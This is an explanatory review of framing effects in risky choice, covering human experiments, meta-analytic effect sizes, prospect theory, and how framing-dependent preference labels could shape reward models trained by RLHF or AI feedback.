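# Framing Sensitivity of Human and AI Preference Labels on Risky Outcomes

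## What does it mean for a preference label to depend on framing?

A framing effect is a change in choice or judgment that comes from describing the same facts in different words. The standard example is a problem that Tversky and Kahneman gave students in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). The United States is preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people and must choose between two programmes. Some students read that one programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Other students read that under one programme 400 people would die for certain, and the other offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Both groups faced the same two programmes, because if 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die.

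The two versions differ in their reference point, the state of affairs against which an outcome counts as a gain or a loss. Describing outcomes as people "saved" makes 600 deaths the reference point, so each survivor is a gain, whereas describing them as people who "die" makes no deaths the reference point, so each death is a loss.

Theories of rational choice hold that a change of this sort should make no difference. Under this principle, called description invariance, equivalent descriptions of a choice should yield the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call it invariance and note that the economist Kenneth Arrow called it extensionality. In their version, two descriptions are equivalent if the chooser would, on reflection, regard them as the same problem, and the choices should then match even without that reflection. When data conflicted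 with the theory, theorists had been willing to give up other axioms, including transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C), but they kept invariance, mostly without stating it. A theory that represents an option as a list of outcomes and probabilities already assumes invariance, because the list leaves out the wording.

A chooser can satisfy invariance by translating every description into one standard form, such as the number of survivors. Valuing each option only by its average outcome would also work, since the average is 200 survivors out of 600 under any wording. People can disagree about which descriptions are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* attributes part of the framing effect to such omissions.

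A preference label is a record that a person or an AI system judged one answer better than another. It depends on framing if the same labeller, given the same facts in other words, would have recorded the opposite judgment. Researchers can't tell this from a single label, so they have to give matched wordings to two groups, or to the same labeller twice, and compare the results. For choices between a sure option and a gamble, the usual measure is the framing gap, which is the percentage choosing the sure option under gain wording minus the percentage choosing it under loss wording. If 70% of labellers took the sure option under gain wording and 45% under loss wording, the gap would be 25 percentage points. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) computes the same quantity for AI systems.

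### Three kinds of framing

The disease problem is a case of risky-choice framing, which describes a sure option and a gamble either both in terms of gains or both in terms of losses. Attribute framing needs no gamble. It describes one property of one thing positively or negatively, as when a surgeon quotes 90% survival or 10% mortality for the same operation. Polarity framing keeps the facts the same but changes whether the question asks if a property holds or if its negation holds. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked language models whether a text was toxic and, separately, whether the same text was non-toxic.

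Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) distinguished risky-choice framing from attribute framing in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* to explain why studies of positive and negative wording disagreed. They argued that researchers had used "framing" for several different manipulations, which tapped different mental processes. They also described goal framing, which concerns how persuasive a message is. In *A New Look at Framing Effects*, Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002) gave the same 102 people all three kinds of framing, each in both wordings, over two sessions a week apart. Risky-choice and attribute framing produced reliable effects, but goal framing did not. How strongly a person reacted to one kind was not significantly related to how strongly they reacted to another. With 102 people, the study could have missed a weak relation, but it should have detected a strong one.

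Polarity framing is further removed from the classic gain–loss effect, as Hwang and colleagues accept of their own rewording. In the disease problem, a consistent person picks the same programme under both wordings, whereas a consistent judge asked whether a text is toxic and then whether it is non-toxic has to switch between "yes" and "no". A model that answers "yes" to everything will therefore contradict itself on every such pair, even if it doesn't treat gains and losses differently. Huang (2026) notes in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* that "no" in a yes/no question is at once a verdict, a particular word and the option printed last, so a rise in "no" answers does not by itself show a change of judgment.

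A benchmark's "framing effect" test may therefore not cover the effect a reader has in mind. The test of that name in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) measures attribute framing. A model reads a percentage, or the complementary percentage for the opposite property, and gives a rating on a seven-point scale. A model could pass this test and still switch to the gamble when the disease problem is worded in terms of deaths.

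### From labels to a trained model

Preference labels matter because developers train models on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a labeller reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Some interfaces collect finer judgments, such as a position on an eight-point scale between the two answers. But training typically reduces these to a binary signal, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. The chosen answer may be incorrect, because the labeller only has to judge it better than the other one.

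The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score. The standard rule for fitting it is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, describes as a useful approximation and not a law of nature. For a prompt x and answers A and B, it sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance of preferring A. A one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average loss, −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), over the labels. If 70% of labellers prefer A to B, the best-fitting lead for A is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding five points to every answer's score would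 not change them.

Next comes the policy, the model whose answers the reward shapes. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's answers y. The right-hand term penalises the policy for moving away from the model that training started from, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Labellers take no part at this stage. Optimisation pushes the policy towards whatever patterns the reward model learned from the labels, including any that the labellers would reject.

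All this presupposes that there is a preference to find. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists the assumptions that RLHF took over from older fields, including that preferences exist and can be quantified and measured. It also notes that reinforcement learning assumes a stable reward, while human preferences drift over time. Framing is arguably a worse problem than drift, because the same person can give conflicting labels on the same afternoon even though the outcomes haven't changed.

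In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that the biases psychologists have documented probably affect raters' judgments too, and make it harder for reward models to learn what people value. Their main example is that reward models give longer answers higher scores, perhaps because tired raters fall back on the rule that longer is better. They also name risk aversion, acquiescence (a tendency to agree) and the effects of seeing an item early or late. They don't mention framing in this list, but they don't present the list as exhaustive.

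Random labelling errors tend to cancel out over a large dataset, but a bias that many labellers share may not. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that, under stated assumptions, a systematic distortion in distressed raters' labels can survive aggregation, enter the reward and change the policy's answers. Its parameter values are illustrative, so it shows how this could happen but not how large the effect would be.

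### When the labeller is a model

AI judges now do much of the labelling. An AI judge is a language model that a developer asks to compare, grade or classify outputs in place of a person. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used one to train an assistant at the AI company Anthropic. The assistant wrote two answers to a prompt designed to elicit harmful behaviour. The judge then answered a multiple-choice question about which answer was better according to a written principle, such as avoiding harm. Its choices became the labels for harmlessness, while people supplied the labels for helpfulness. As in RLHF, the researchers then trained a reward model (which they call a preference model) on the labels and used its scores to train the assistant by reinforcement learning.

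Price explains much of the shift to AI feedback. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 7* that a human preference label costs between one and ten dollars or more, and an AI label less than a cent. He reports that AI feedback became the default, though leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. He also repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates, that human labels are noisy but have low bias, while AI labels have little noise but high bias. If this holds for wording, an AI judge with a framing effect would reproduce it in label after label, and buying more labels from the same judge would not remove it.

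### Where wording enters a label

Suppose a patient with lung cancer asks an assistant whether to choose surgery or radiation. Tversky and Kahneman cite figures for this choice from a study by McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky (1982). Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the operation and its aftermath, and 34 are alive after five years. Of 100 who have radiation, all survive the treatment, and 22 are alive after five years. Neither treatment has a certain outcome, so this is not risky-choice framing in the strict sense, but wording can still affect a label on the assistant's advice at three points.

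A preference label can depend on the prompt frame, which is the wording of the problem shown to the labeller. For example, a patient choosing between surgery and radiation can write that 90 in 100 people survive surgery or that 10 in 100 die. McNeil and colleagues found that surgery was more attractive relative to radiation when the figures gave the probability of living rather than dying. A labeller comparing the same two answers may therefore favour the one that recommends surgery after reading the survival version and the one that recommends radiation after reading the mortality version.

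The response frame is the wording of the answers being compared. Suppose the patient supplies no figures and both answers recommend surgery, but one gives the five-year outcome as 34 in 100 alive and the other as 66 in 100 dead. A labeller who prefers the survival wording is not obviously making a mistake, because the answer is addressed to a frightened person and tact is part of its quality. But if the answers recommend different treatments, and the labeller prefers surgery over radiation when the surgery answer gives survivors but radiation when it gives deaths, the label no longer reflects the merits of the advice.

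The last kind of framing is the question frame, the wording of the question put to the labeller. If ties are not allowed, a consistent labeller should pick one answer when asked "Which answer is safer for the patient?" and the other when asked "Which answer is more dangerous?" Real data collection has used both kinds of question. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked workers on one task to choose the more helpful and honest answer, and asked workers on another task, who were trying to provoke bad behaviour, to choose the more harmful one. Training a harmless model on the second set of choices requires reversing them, which assumes that labellers would have picked the other answer if asked for the less harmful one. The design doesn't test this assumption, because the two tasks differed in far more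 than wording.

The same choice arises with rubrics, the lists of written criteria that an AI judge uses to score an answer. Lambert reproduces a template with positive weights for essential content and negative weights for common mistakes. A developer could use this template to reward the assistant for mentioning the risk of dying in surgery, or to penalise the assistant for omitting it.

Framing can enter through the prompt, the answers, or the question put to the labeller. The reward model takes the prompt and the answers as inputs, so it can in principle learn that labellers choose differently after reading mortality figures. It normally does not receive the question. If some labellers are asked which answer is "safer" and others which is "more dangerous", and the developer reverses the second set of labels, the training data does not show which question produced each label.

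### Three claims that need different evidence

The worry that AI systems inherit human framing effects combines three claims, and any of them can fail while another holds.

One claim is that models are sensitive to framing. This is the easiest claim to test, by giving a model the same problem in two wordings many times and comparing the answers.

Another claim is that preference labels cause a model's sensitivity to framing. The sensitivity alone cannot establish this, because a language model is trained on a large amount of human writing before any preference labels, and that writing includes typical human reactions to losses. Comparing the same model before and after preference training would provide good evidence. Training copies of one model on labels that differ only in the wording the labellers read would provide better evidence.

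A model can be highly sensitive to framing even if loss wording doesn't always shift its choices in the same direction, such as towards the gamble. *DeFrame* (2026), which studies social bias rather than risk, found that whether positive or negative wording did more damage depended on the task and the demographic group, although the pattern for a given task was fairly stable across models. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a case study of one decision model, loss wording raised the probability given to the risky option in the original test scenario but lowered it by about 11 points in an edited version. Shifts in opposite directions cancel in an average, so a model can have a framing gap near zero over a large set of problems and still be highly sensitive on each of them.

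## How much does gain or loss wording change what people choose, and is it a mistake?

In the original disease experiment, 72% of the 152 students who read about lives saved chose the sure option, compared with 22% of the 155 others who read about deaths. The framing gap was 50 percentage points, enough to move a clear majority from one programme to the other. Tversky and Kahneman collected these answers on short classroom questionnaires at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia, and they saw the same reversal in other groups, including university faculty and physicians.

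The effect has held up well, but later studies put it at about half that size.

### How large is the effect?

Psychologists usually report framing effects as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

The most trustworthy estimate probably comes from the 2014 Many Labs project, which ran one computer-based protocol on 36 separate samples. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues report in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* that 6,271 people answered the disease problem, with an effect size of d = 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original experiment. The effect was statistically significant in the expected direction in 86% of the samples and in the opposite direction in none. Its size varied between samples no more than would be expected by chance,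 with no detectable difference between online and laboratory participants or between those in the United States and elsewhere. The project counted every sample regardless of its result, so journals' preference for positive findings can't have inflated the estimate.

Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, translates d = 0.60 into a rise from 36% to 64% in the share making a given choice, or 28 percentage points. Estimates made directly in percentage points are similar. A 1999 meta-analysis pooled the results of more than 40 studies modelled on the disease problem and found that 63% of people chose the sure option under gain wording and 41% under loss wording, a gap of 22 points. DeKay, Rubinchik and colleagues, in *Accelerating psychological science with metastudies*, tested versions of the problem about human lives, money, animals or crops, using 13 different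 probabilities and varying the size of the stakes, the order of the options and the page layout. The average gap was about 26 points, and the effect appeared under almost all of these variations. An international survey during the COVID-19 pandemic gave a disease problem to over 100,000 people in 49 countries and found an effect of about 0.61, on a scale interpreted much like d.

Meta-analyses disagree about publication bias, the tendency of journals to print significant results and leave out the rest. Kühberger's first meta-analysis, in 1998, pooled more than 200 effects from about 30,000 people and found d = 0.31 without correcting for this bias. Steiger and Kühberger repeated and extended the work in 2018 with a correction, and the estimate rose to 0.52. Kühberger takes this to mean that framing research has no publication bias.

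McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) reached a different conclusion in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, which pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, covering the disease problem and other moral scenarios. They found d = 0.50 in studies that gave each wording to a different group, but small studies with small effects were scarce, and many results were suspiciously close to the threshold for significance. They then added 93 hypothetical missing studies, enough to make the spread of results look symmetrical, and the estimate fell to 0.22.

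That correction is probably too severe for the disease problem. Results vary widely from task to task, which can make their spread lopsided even if researchers published every study. The Many Labs figure needed no correction and is nearly three times as large as the corrected one. For a less familiar scenario with no such replication, the corrected figure gives some reason to be cautious about trusting a few small published studies.

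The size of the framing effect also depends on the task. In the 2018 meta-analysis, d ranged from 0.16 to 0.91 depending on design and topic. Attribute framing may be weaker on average than risky-choice framing. In *A meta-analytic review of framming [sic] effect*, Piñon and Gambara pooled 51 studies published between 1997 and 2003 and found an effect of 0.26 for attribute framing and 0.44 for risky-choice framing. The effect also varies with what people are asked to report. In a meta-analysis of framed information about food, which Kühberger cites, the effect was 0.82 on attitudes but only 0.05 on intentions. Since a preference label is a stated judgment with no consequences for the labeller, it may be closer to an attitude than to an intention.

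Real stakes don't remove the effect. Kühberger and colleagues varied both the size of the payoffs and whether they were real, and found the usual pattern for larger sums. With small sums, people gambled under either wording, presumably because little depended on the result. Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much either. Nielsen's *The Framing Effect in UX* reports a lung cancer study by McNeil and colleagues of 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians. When the statistics were given as survival rates, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when they were given as death rates.

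### What happens when one person sees both frames?

Most of these experiments give each person one wording, so they measure a difference between groups. A gap of 20 points therefore does not show that wording affects 20% of people and leaves the other 80% alone. McDonald and colleagues criticise an earlier meta-analysis for drawing this kind of conclusion.

If each person would always give the same answer to the same version, the framing gap is a lower bound on the share of people whose choice depends on the wording. Some people would take the sure option under both wordings, and some would take the gamble under both. They add equally to both percentages, so they don't affect the gap. Others would switch in the usual direction, from the sure option under gain wording to the gamble under loss wording, and some may switch the opposite way. The gap is the share who switch in the usual direction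 minus the share who switch the opposite way. The 1981 gap of 50 points would arise if exactly half the students switched in the usual direction and nobody switched the opposite way. It would also arise if 72% switched in the usual direction and 22% switched the opposite way, in which case wording would decide the choice for 94% of them.

A gap can also occur without the majority choice reversing. Kühberger gives an invented example in which 10 of 30 people choose the sure option under gain wording and 3 of 30 under loss wording. The 23-point gap is statistically significant, but most people gamble in both groups. This doesn't fit the usual reading of prospect theory, which predicts that most people will choose the sure option under gain wording.

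Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers have to give both versions to the same people to find out who switches. When they do, the effect usually remains. Levin and colleagues found it in participants who saw the two wordings a week apart. McDonald and colleagues found 19 articles that tested the same people under both wordings, with an average d of 0.67. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.50 found between groups, so it doesn't show that seeing both frames makes the effect larger. The within-person figure divides the average change by the spread of the changes, while the between-group figure divides by the spread of the answers.

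People can show less of the effect when they notice that they are seeing the same problem twice. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (Mandel and Kapler, 2018) describes a study in which people who enjoy effortful thinking were swayed as much as everyone else when they saw only one wording. When they saw both, they gave matching answers more often than others did, probably because they recognised the problem the second time. A study that showed the two wordings a week apart found no such difference. So a consistency check that shows a labeller both versions in quick succession may measure memory as much as judgment.

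Putting both descriptions into one problem has a stronger effect. In a 2001 experiment, Druckman worded the sure option as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and the framing effect disappeared. Kühberger points out that this version adds both the second word and the second number, so the result doesn't show which of them matters.

### How prospect theory explains the reversal

Tversky and Kahneman explained their result with prospect theory, their account of how people evaluate risky options. In this theory, people value gains and losses from a reference point, and each additional unit counts for less than the one before, so the difference between 0 and 100 deaths feels larger than that between 500 and 600. The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which are too high for small probabilities and too low for moderate and large ones.

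In the 1992 version of the theory, with the typical values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from choices about money, the value of an outcome x is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses.

The exponent 0.88 bends the curve, so that doubling an outcome less than doubles its value. The factor 2.25 is loss aversion, which makes a loss count for more than a gain of the same size. The weight on a probability p is

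w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c), with c = 0.61 for gains and c = 0.69 for losses.

Under gain wording, the sure option saves 200 lives and the gamble has a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Saving nobody has a value of zero, so that outcome adds nothing to the gamble's value.

- Sure option: 200^0.88 ≈ 106
- Gamble: w(1/3) · 600^0.88 ≈ 0.336 × 278.5 ≈ 94

The sure option wins. Under loss wording, the sure option is 400 deaths and the gamble is a two-in-three chance of 600.

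- Sure option: −2.25 · 400^0.88 ≈ −439
- Gamble: w(2/3) · (−2.25 · 600^0.88) ≈ 0.564 × −626.5 ≈ −353

The gamble is less bad, so it wins.

Loss aversion, the tendency for losses to hurt more than equal gains please, doesn't affect the choice in this calculation, although popular explanations of the disease problem, including Nielsen's, often mention it. Under loss wording, the factor 2.25 multiplies both options, so removing it changes their values to about −195 and −157 but leaves the choice the same. Loss aversion matters when one option mixes gains and losses, such as a coin toss to win or lose $100, which many people refuse.

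The choice reverses because of the bend in the value curve. It would still reverse if people kept the bend but used the true probabilities, with the gamble worth about 93 under gain wording and −418 under loss wording. If they kept the decision weights but valued every life equally, the gamble would win under both wordings, although only by about 202 to 200 under gain wording. Under loss wording, the decision weights account for about three quarters of the gamble's lead, because people weigh a two-in-three chance of disaster as if it were 56%.

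The calculation doesn't account for disagreement between people or careless answers. Taken literally, it predicts that everyone with these parameters chooses the sure option under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording, but more than a quarter of the students in 1981 chose the gamble under gain wording. Kühberger criticizes the theory for having no error model, meaning it doesn't specify how much variation to expect. The 1992 version also predicts that the pattern should reverse when probabilities are low, with people gambling for gains and choosing the sure option for losses. The 1999 meta-analysis found no such reversal.

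### The case that it is a mistake

Tversky and Kahneman's best evidence that these attitudes lead people to make mistakes is an experiment in which 150 people considered two decisions together and made both. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. As prospect theory predicts, most people (73%) chose both the sure gain and the gamble on the loss.

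Those choices add up to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The combination that only 3% chose, gambling on the gain and accepting the sure loss, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. It is $10 better whatever happens. When another 86 people saw the combinations added up, all of them picked the better one. A modified version with real payoffs produced a similar pattern of choices. It is hard to describe the popular combination as an expression of what people value, since nobody chose it when they saw the totals.

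The disease problem offers no such demonstration, because the two programmes save the same number of people on average and neither is plainly better. McDonald and colleagues argue more generally that if a person reaches opposite judgments under two morally equivalent wordings, at least one judgment must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which. The argument is sound, but it depends on the wordings being equivalent for the person who reads them. The main defences of framing deny that they are, or deny that equivalence is enough to show a mistake.

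### Does "200 saved" mean "at least 200"?

Mandel argued in 2014 that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved". English speakers often use numbers this way, so someone who says they have $20 for a taxi may have $30. On this reading the two sure options differ, because "at least 200 saved" allows 200 to 600 survivors, while "at least 400 will die" allows 0 to 200. A person could then prefer the sure option under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording without being inconsistent.

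To test this, Mandel gave people a version with 600 lives at risk in a war-torn region, then asked how they had understood the number. 64% had read it as "at least". Mandel and Kapler report that the framing effect appeared among these people but not among those who had read the number as exact. Among the few who had read it as "at most", the effect reversed, as the argument implies.

This is good evidence that people's reading is correlated with their choice, but weaker evidence that it causes the choice. People reported their reading after seeing the problem, and somebody who has just chosen the sure option may settle on "at least 200" to justify it. A more direct test adds the word "exactly" to the options. Mandel predicted that this would eliminate the effect, and his own experiments supported him. The research blog Data Colada reran the comparison and found that the effect survived the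 more precise wording. So the "at least" reading probably explains some people's choices, but not the whole effect. A labelling task can easily rule out that reading by writing "exactly" in the options.

### Do people compare only the gist?

According to fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed, people rely little on the numbers in a problem and reduce it to the simplest contrast that will decide it. Under gain wording they compare "some people will be saved" with "some people will be saved or nobody will be saved", so the sure option looks better. Under loss wording they compare "some people will die" with "some people will die or nobody will die", so the gamble looks better.

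Fuzzy-trace theory and prospect theory disagree about what happens when the gamble mentions only the one-in-three chance of saving 600 people and omits the two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Under prospect theory, the framing effect should stay the same, because the missing branch had a value of zero anyway. Under fuzzy-trace theory, the effect should vanish, because the contrast between "some" and "none" is gone. Kühberger and Tanner ran this test in 2010, and Zhou, Liu and colleagues set out to repeat it exactly in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021). In Kühberger's summary of his research, the effect vanishes when the gamble loses that clause, and also when the sure option gains one, as in "200 people saved and 400 people not saved". Other additions and deletions can enlarge or reverse the effect, even when the words "saved" and "die" stay where they were.

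These results are strong evidence against the simple prospect theory calculation. They don't establish the gist account, because a sure option that mentions only survivors is also more pleasant to read than one that mentions survivors and deaths, so an explanation based on emotion would make similar predictions. Kühberger and Gradl found in 2013 that when people rated each option separately, the wording changed their rating of the sure option but barely changed their rating of the gamble. The gist account also has an internal problem. The gamble saves either everyone or nobody, so describing its good outcome as "some saved" works only if "some" can include "all", which brings back a version of the "at least" reading.

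If people do choose by gist, they are not obviously choosing badly, because making sure that somebody survives is a defensible goal. But a person with that goal should choose the sure option under both wordings, since it guarantees 200 survivors either way.

### Does the choice of words carry information?

Sher and McKenzie argued in 2006 that speakers tend to describe a thing by the property that exceeds expectations. For example, people are more likely to call a cup half full if it was empty before, and half empty if it was full. A listener who hears that a programme will save 200 people can therefore infer that 200 is more than the speaker expected, and perhaps that the speaker favours the programme. Logically equivalent descriptions can thus give a listener different information, which Sher and McKenzie call information leakage.

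*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* uses "error" for a violation of a rational norm in a laboratory and reserves "mistake" for something with consequences under natural conditions. A habit of inferring meaning from a speaker's choice of words could produce errors in an experiment, where researchers assign the wording at random, but serve people well elsewhere.

Labelling projects could test this account by telling people that a coin toss chose the wording. People could then infer nothing from the wording, so the framing effect should shrink. If it stayed the same size, it would need another explanation. McDonald and colleagues reply that defenders would have to show leakage case by case, and that leakage doesn't change the measured size of the effects.

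Evidence from animals also suggests that language can't fully explain framing effects. Kühberger describes an experiment in which Marsh and Kacelnik trained starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven. The birds then chose between a key that always gave four pellets and a key that gave two or six with equal probability. Four pellets is a gain to a bird expecting one and a loss to a bird expecting seven, and the starlings showed a framing effect comparable to the human one, though they could not have inferred anything from a speaker's wording. But the birds' expectations came from experience with food, while the students in 1981 had only a choice of verb to go on. The experiment therefore shows that reference points matter, but not that a different verb is a good reason to change one's reference point.

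### Can it be rational to value one outcome in two ways?

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that it can be rational to value an outcome differently under two descriptions, even for someone who knows that both describe the same outcome. In one of his examples, taken from Greek tragedy, Agamemnon must decide whether to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Describing the killing as "following Artemis's will" brings out different reasons than describing it as "murdering his daughter." Both sets of reasons are genuine, so a person can be torn between them without being confused about the facts.

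Kühberger replies that this is harder to defend when the descriptions are numerical complements, such as a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of failure. The reply seems right for such cases. Agamemnon's two descriptions supply different considerations, because "murdering his daughter" doesn't imply that a goddess has commanded it. But anyone who knows that 600 people are at risk can work out from the 200 survivors that 400 will die.

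A defender could answer that rescue and death are different moral considerations, even when the number of people saved determines the number who die. A health official might feel both a duty to rescue people who can certainly be saved and a refusal to accept anyone's certain death. But the official has both reasons under both wordings. If they think only of the duty when they read "saved" and only of the refusal when they read "die", they overlook one of their two reasons each time. Bermúdez's defence is stronger for someone who has considered both descriptions and still feels conflicted than for someone who has seen only one and would be surprised by the other.

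So it matters what people choose on reflection, which was also Tversky and Kahneman's test of whether two problems are the same. The evidence is mixed. Mandel and Kapler cite one experiment where asking people to write a justification eliminated the framing effect, and another where listing the advantages and disadvantages of medical treatments reduced it. But in their own two experiments, with 190 students and 316 online workers, no measure of a reflective or numerate thinking style predicted who would follow the frame.

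The order of people's thoughts also matters. Query theory holds that a frame changes which option people first look for reasons to choose, and that these early reasons crowd out later ones. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) found that changing the order of thoughts cut the framing effect from d = 0.92 to d = 0.39. It covers more than risky choice, so these figures don't apply directly to the disease problem. But if a choice depends on which reasons came to mind first, that choice is hard to treat as a settled value.

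### Noise, information or a real value

Someone collecting preference labels would need to treat these explanations differently. Suppose labellers compare two answers about an epidemic, one recommending the sure programme and the other the gamble, and choose as people did in the 1999 meta-analysis. Then 63% of labels will favour the sure programme if every prompt describes lives saved, and 41% will if every prompt describes deaths. An even mixture of the two wordings will give 52%, which looks like near-indifference.

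If the shift between gain and loss wording is a mistake, mixing the two wordings is better than using only one, because their distortions partly offset each other. The shift is noise only when the wording varies independently of everything else. When the whole dataset takes its wording from one template, the shift biases the labels in one direction.

If the shift is a response to information, mixing the labels discards that information. A patient who writes "I'm told I have a 10% chance of dying" may be revealing a fear that a good answer should address, and a labeller who takes account of it is doing the job properly. But a labeller can't learn anything about a patient from the same phrase in a developer's template. So whether the shift reflects information depends on who chose the words and why, and datasets would have to record this for anyone to use it.

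If the shift reflects a real value, each label is correct under its own description, and the 52% doesn't represent anyone's view. The developer then has to decide which description the trained model should act on, and collecting more data won't settle that choice.

A project could help separate these cases by asking one sample of labellers what they took "200" to mean, telling another that the wording was random, and showing a third their conflicting labels side by side. If labellers in the third sample want to change one label, they have identified a mistake. If they keep both after seeing that the outcomes are identical, that is the best available evidence that the description itself matters to them, and averaging their labels would misrepresent them.

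## What would a reward model learn from labels that depend on wording?

Suppose an assistant receives the disease problem and can recommend either the sure programme or the gamble. Labellers compare the two answers and choose between them in the same proportions as participants in the 1981 experiment. The sure answer is preferred by 72% of labellers when the outcomes are described as lives saved and by 22% when they are described as deaths.

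These numbers are only an illustration. The students in 1981 were choosing a programme, not grading an assistant's advice, and later studies found a gap about half as large. But the arithmetic shows what a reward model could learn from such labels, and under which assumptions. The result depends heavily on whether the reward model's input includes the wording, and on whether the wording is in the prompt or in the answers.

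### When the reward model cannot see the wording

A reward model doesn't receive text that only the labeller reads. Suppose the labelling page opens with a briefing on the epidemic that counts survivors for some labellers and deaths for others, but the dataset stores only the user's request and the two answers. The reward model must then assign the same difference in score between the sure answer and the gamble, whichever briefing the labeller read.

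If a share g of the labels comes from the gain briefing, the share of labels favouring the sure answer is

p = 0.72g + 0.22(1 − g) = 0.22 + 0.5g,

and the best-fitting lead is ln(p/(1 − p)). With 80% gain briefings, 62% of labels favour the sure answer and its lead is +0.49. With 20% gain briefings, only 32% of labels favour it and the lead is −0.75. The lead crosses zero at g = 0.56. A developer who moved from an even split to 60% gain briefings would therefore reverse the reward model's ranking, although labellers would react to each briefing exactly as before. The crossing point depends on the two percentages. With the 63% and 41% from the 1999 meta-analysis, it would be 41%.

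Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. Their examples include the labeller's identity, lapses of rationality and the criterion the labeller applied. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, add the labeller's beliefs about the system being trained. For example, a labeller may prefer that a self-driving car take a short route along a cliff if they think it steers well, but a longer route if they doubt it. In the paper's study, priming human participants with different beliefs about an agent's abilities shifted their preferences.

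Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such labels ranks answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a labeller prefers it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers, with the hidden contexts pooled. When there are only two answers, the one preferred in most of the pooled labels ranks higher, so the ranking flips when p passes 50%.

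With three answers, the reward model's ranking can differ from majority rule. Suppose a neutral answer explains both programmes and recommends neither. When 60% of briefings use the gain frame, 52% of labels favour the sure answer over the gamble. Suppose 55% also favour the sure answer over the neutral one, and 75% favour the gamble over the neutral one. The Borda count is then (52 + 55)/2 = 53.5% for the sure answer and (48 + 75)/2 = 61.5% for the gamble. The reward model would score the gamble higher, even though most labels favour the sure answer in direct comparisons between the two.

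The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. If the developer compared the sure answer with the gamble much more often than with the neutral answer, the direct comparison would affect the scores more and the ranking could change. A real reward model tends to score similar texts similarly, so labels on other problems would affect this one.

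Borda count does not reflect how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to favour leaving it out. Yet the information matters a lot to the minority who need it. They also prove that no method can always recover the average strength of preference from comparisons alone. In the disease problem, 22% could mean that labellers who read about deaths mildly preferred the gamble, or that they found the sure programme appalling.

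Hidden context can be harmless if it adds independent random noise of the same kind to the value of each answer, because the reward model will generally still rank answers by their average value. A framing effect isn't independent across answers, since one briefing shifts the value of both programmes at once.

The same paper shows what can happen when a reward model doesn't receive the question the labellers were asked. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness labels that Bai and colleagues collected from human workers, one on the harmlessness labels, and one on both. They then tested the models on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The reward model trained on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher on about 4% of prompts, compared with 52% for the one trained on helpfulness labels and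 25% for the one trained on both. This isn't a framing effect, because the two labelling tasks had different goals, but a reward model that doesn't receive the question would have the same difficulty with two wordings of one goal.

In practice, the wording may be only partly hidden from the reward model. If gain briefings mostly came with requests about vaccines and loss briefings with requests about quarantine, the model could infer the briefing from the topic. It would then learn to prefer cautious advice about vaccines and bold advice about quarantine, even if no labeler held that view.

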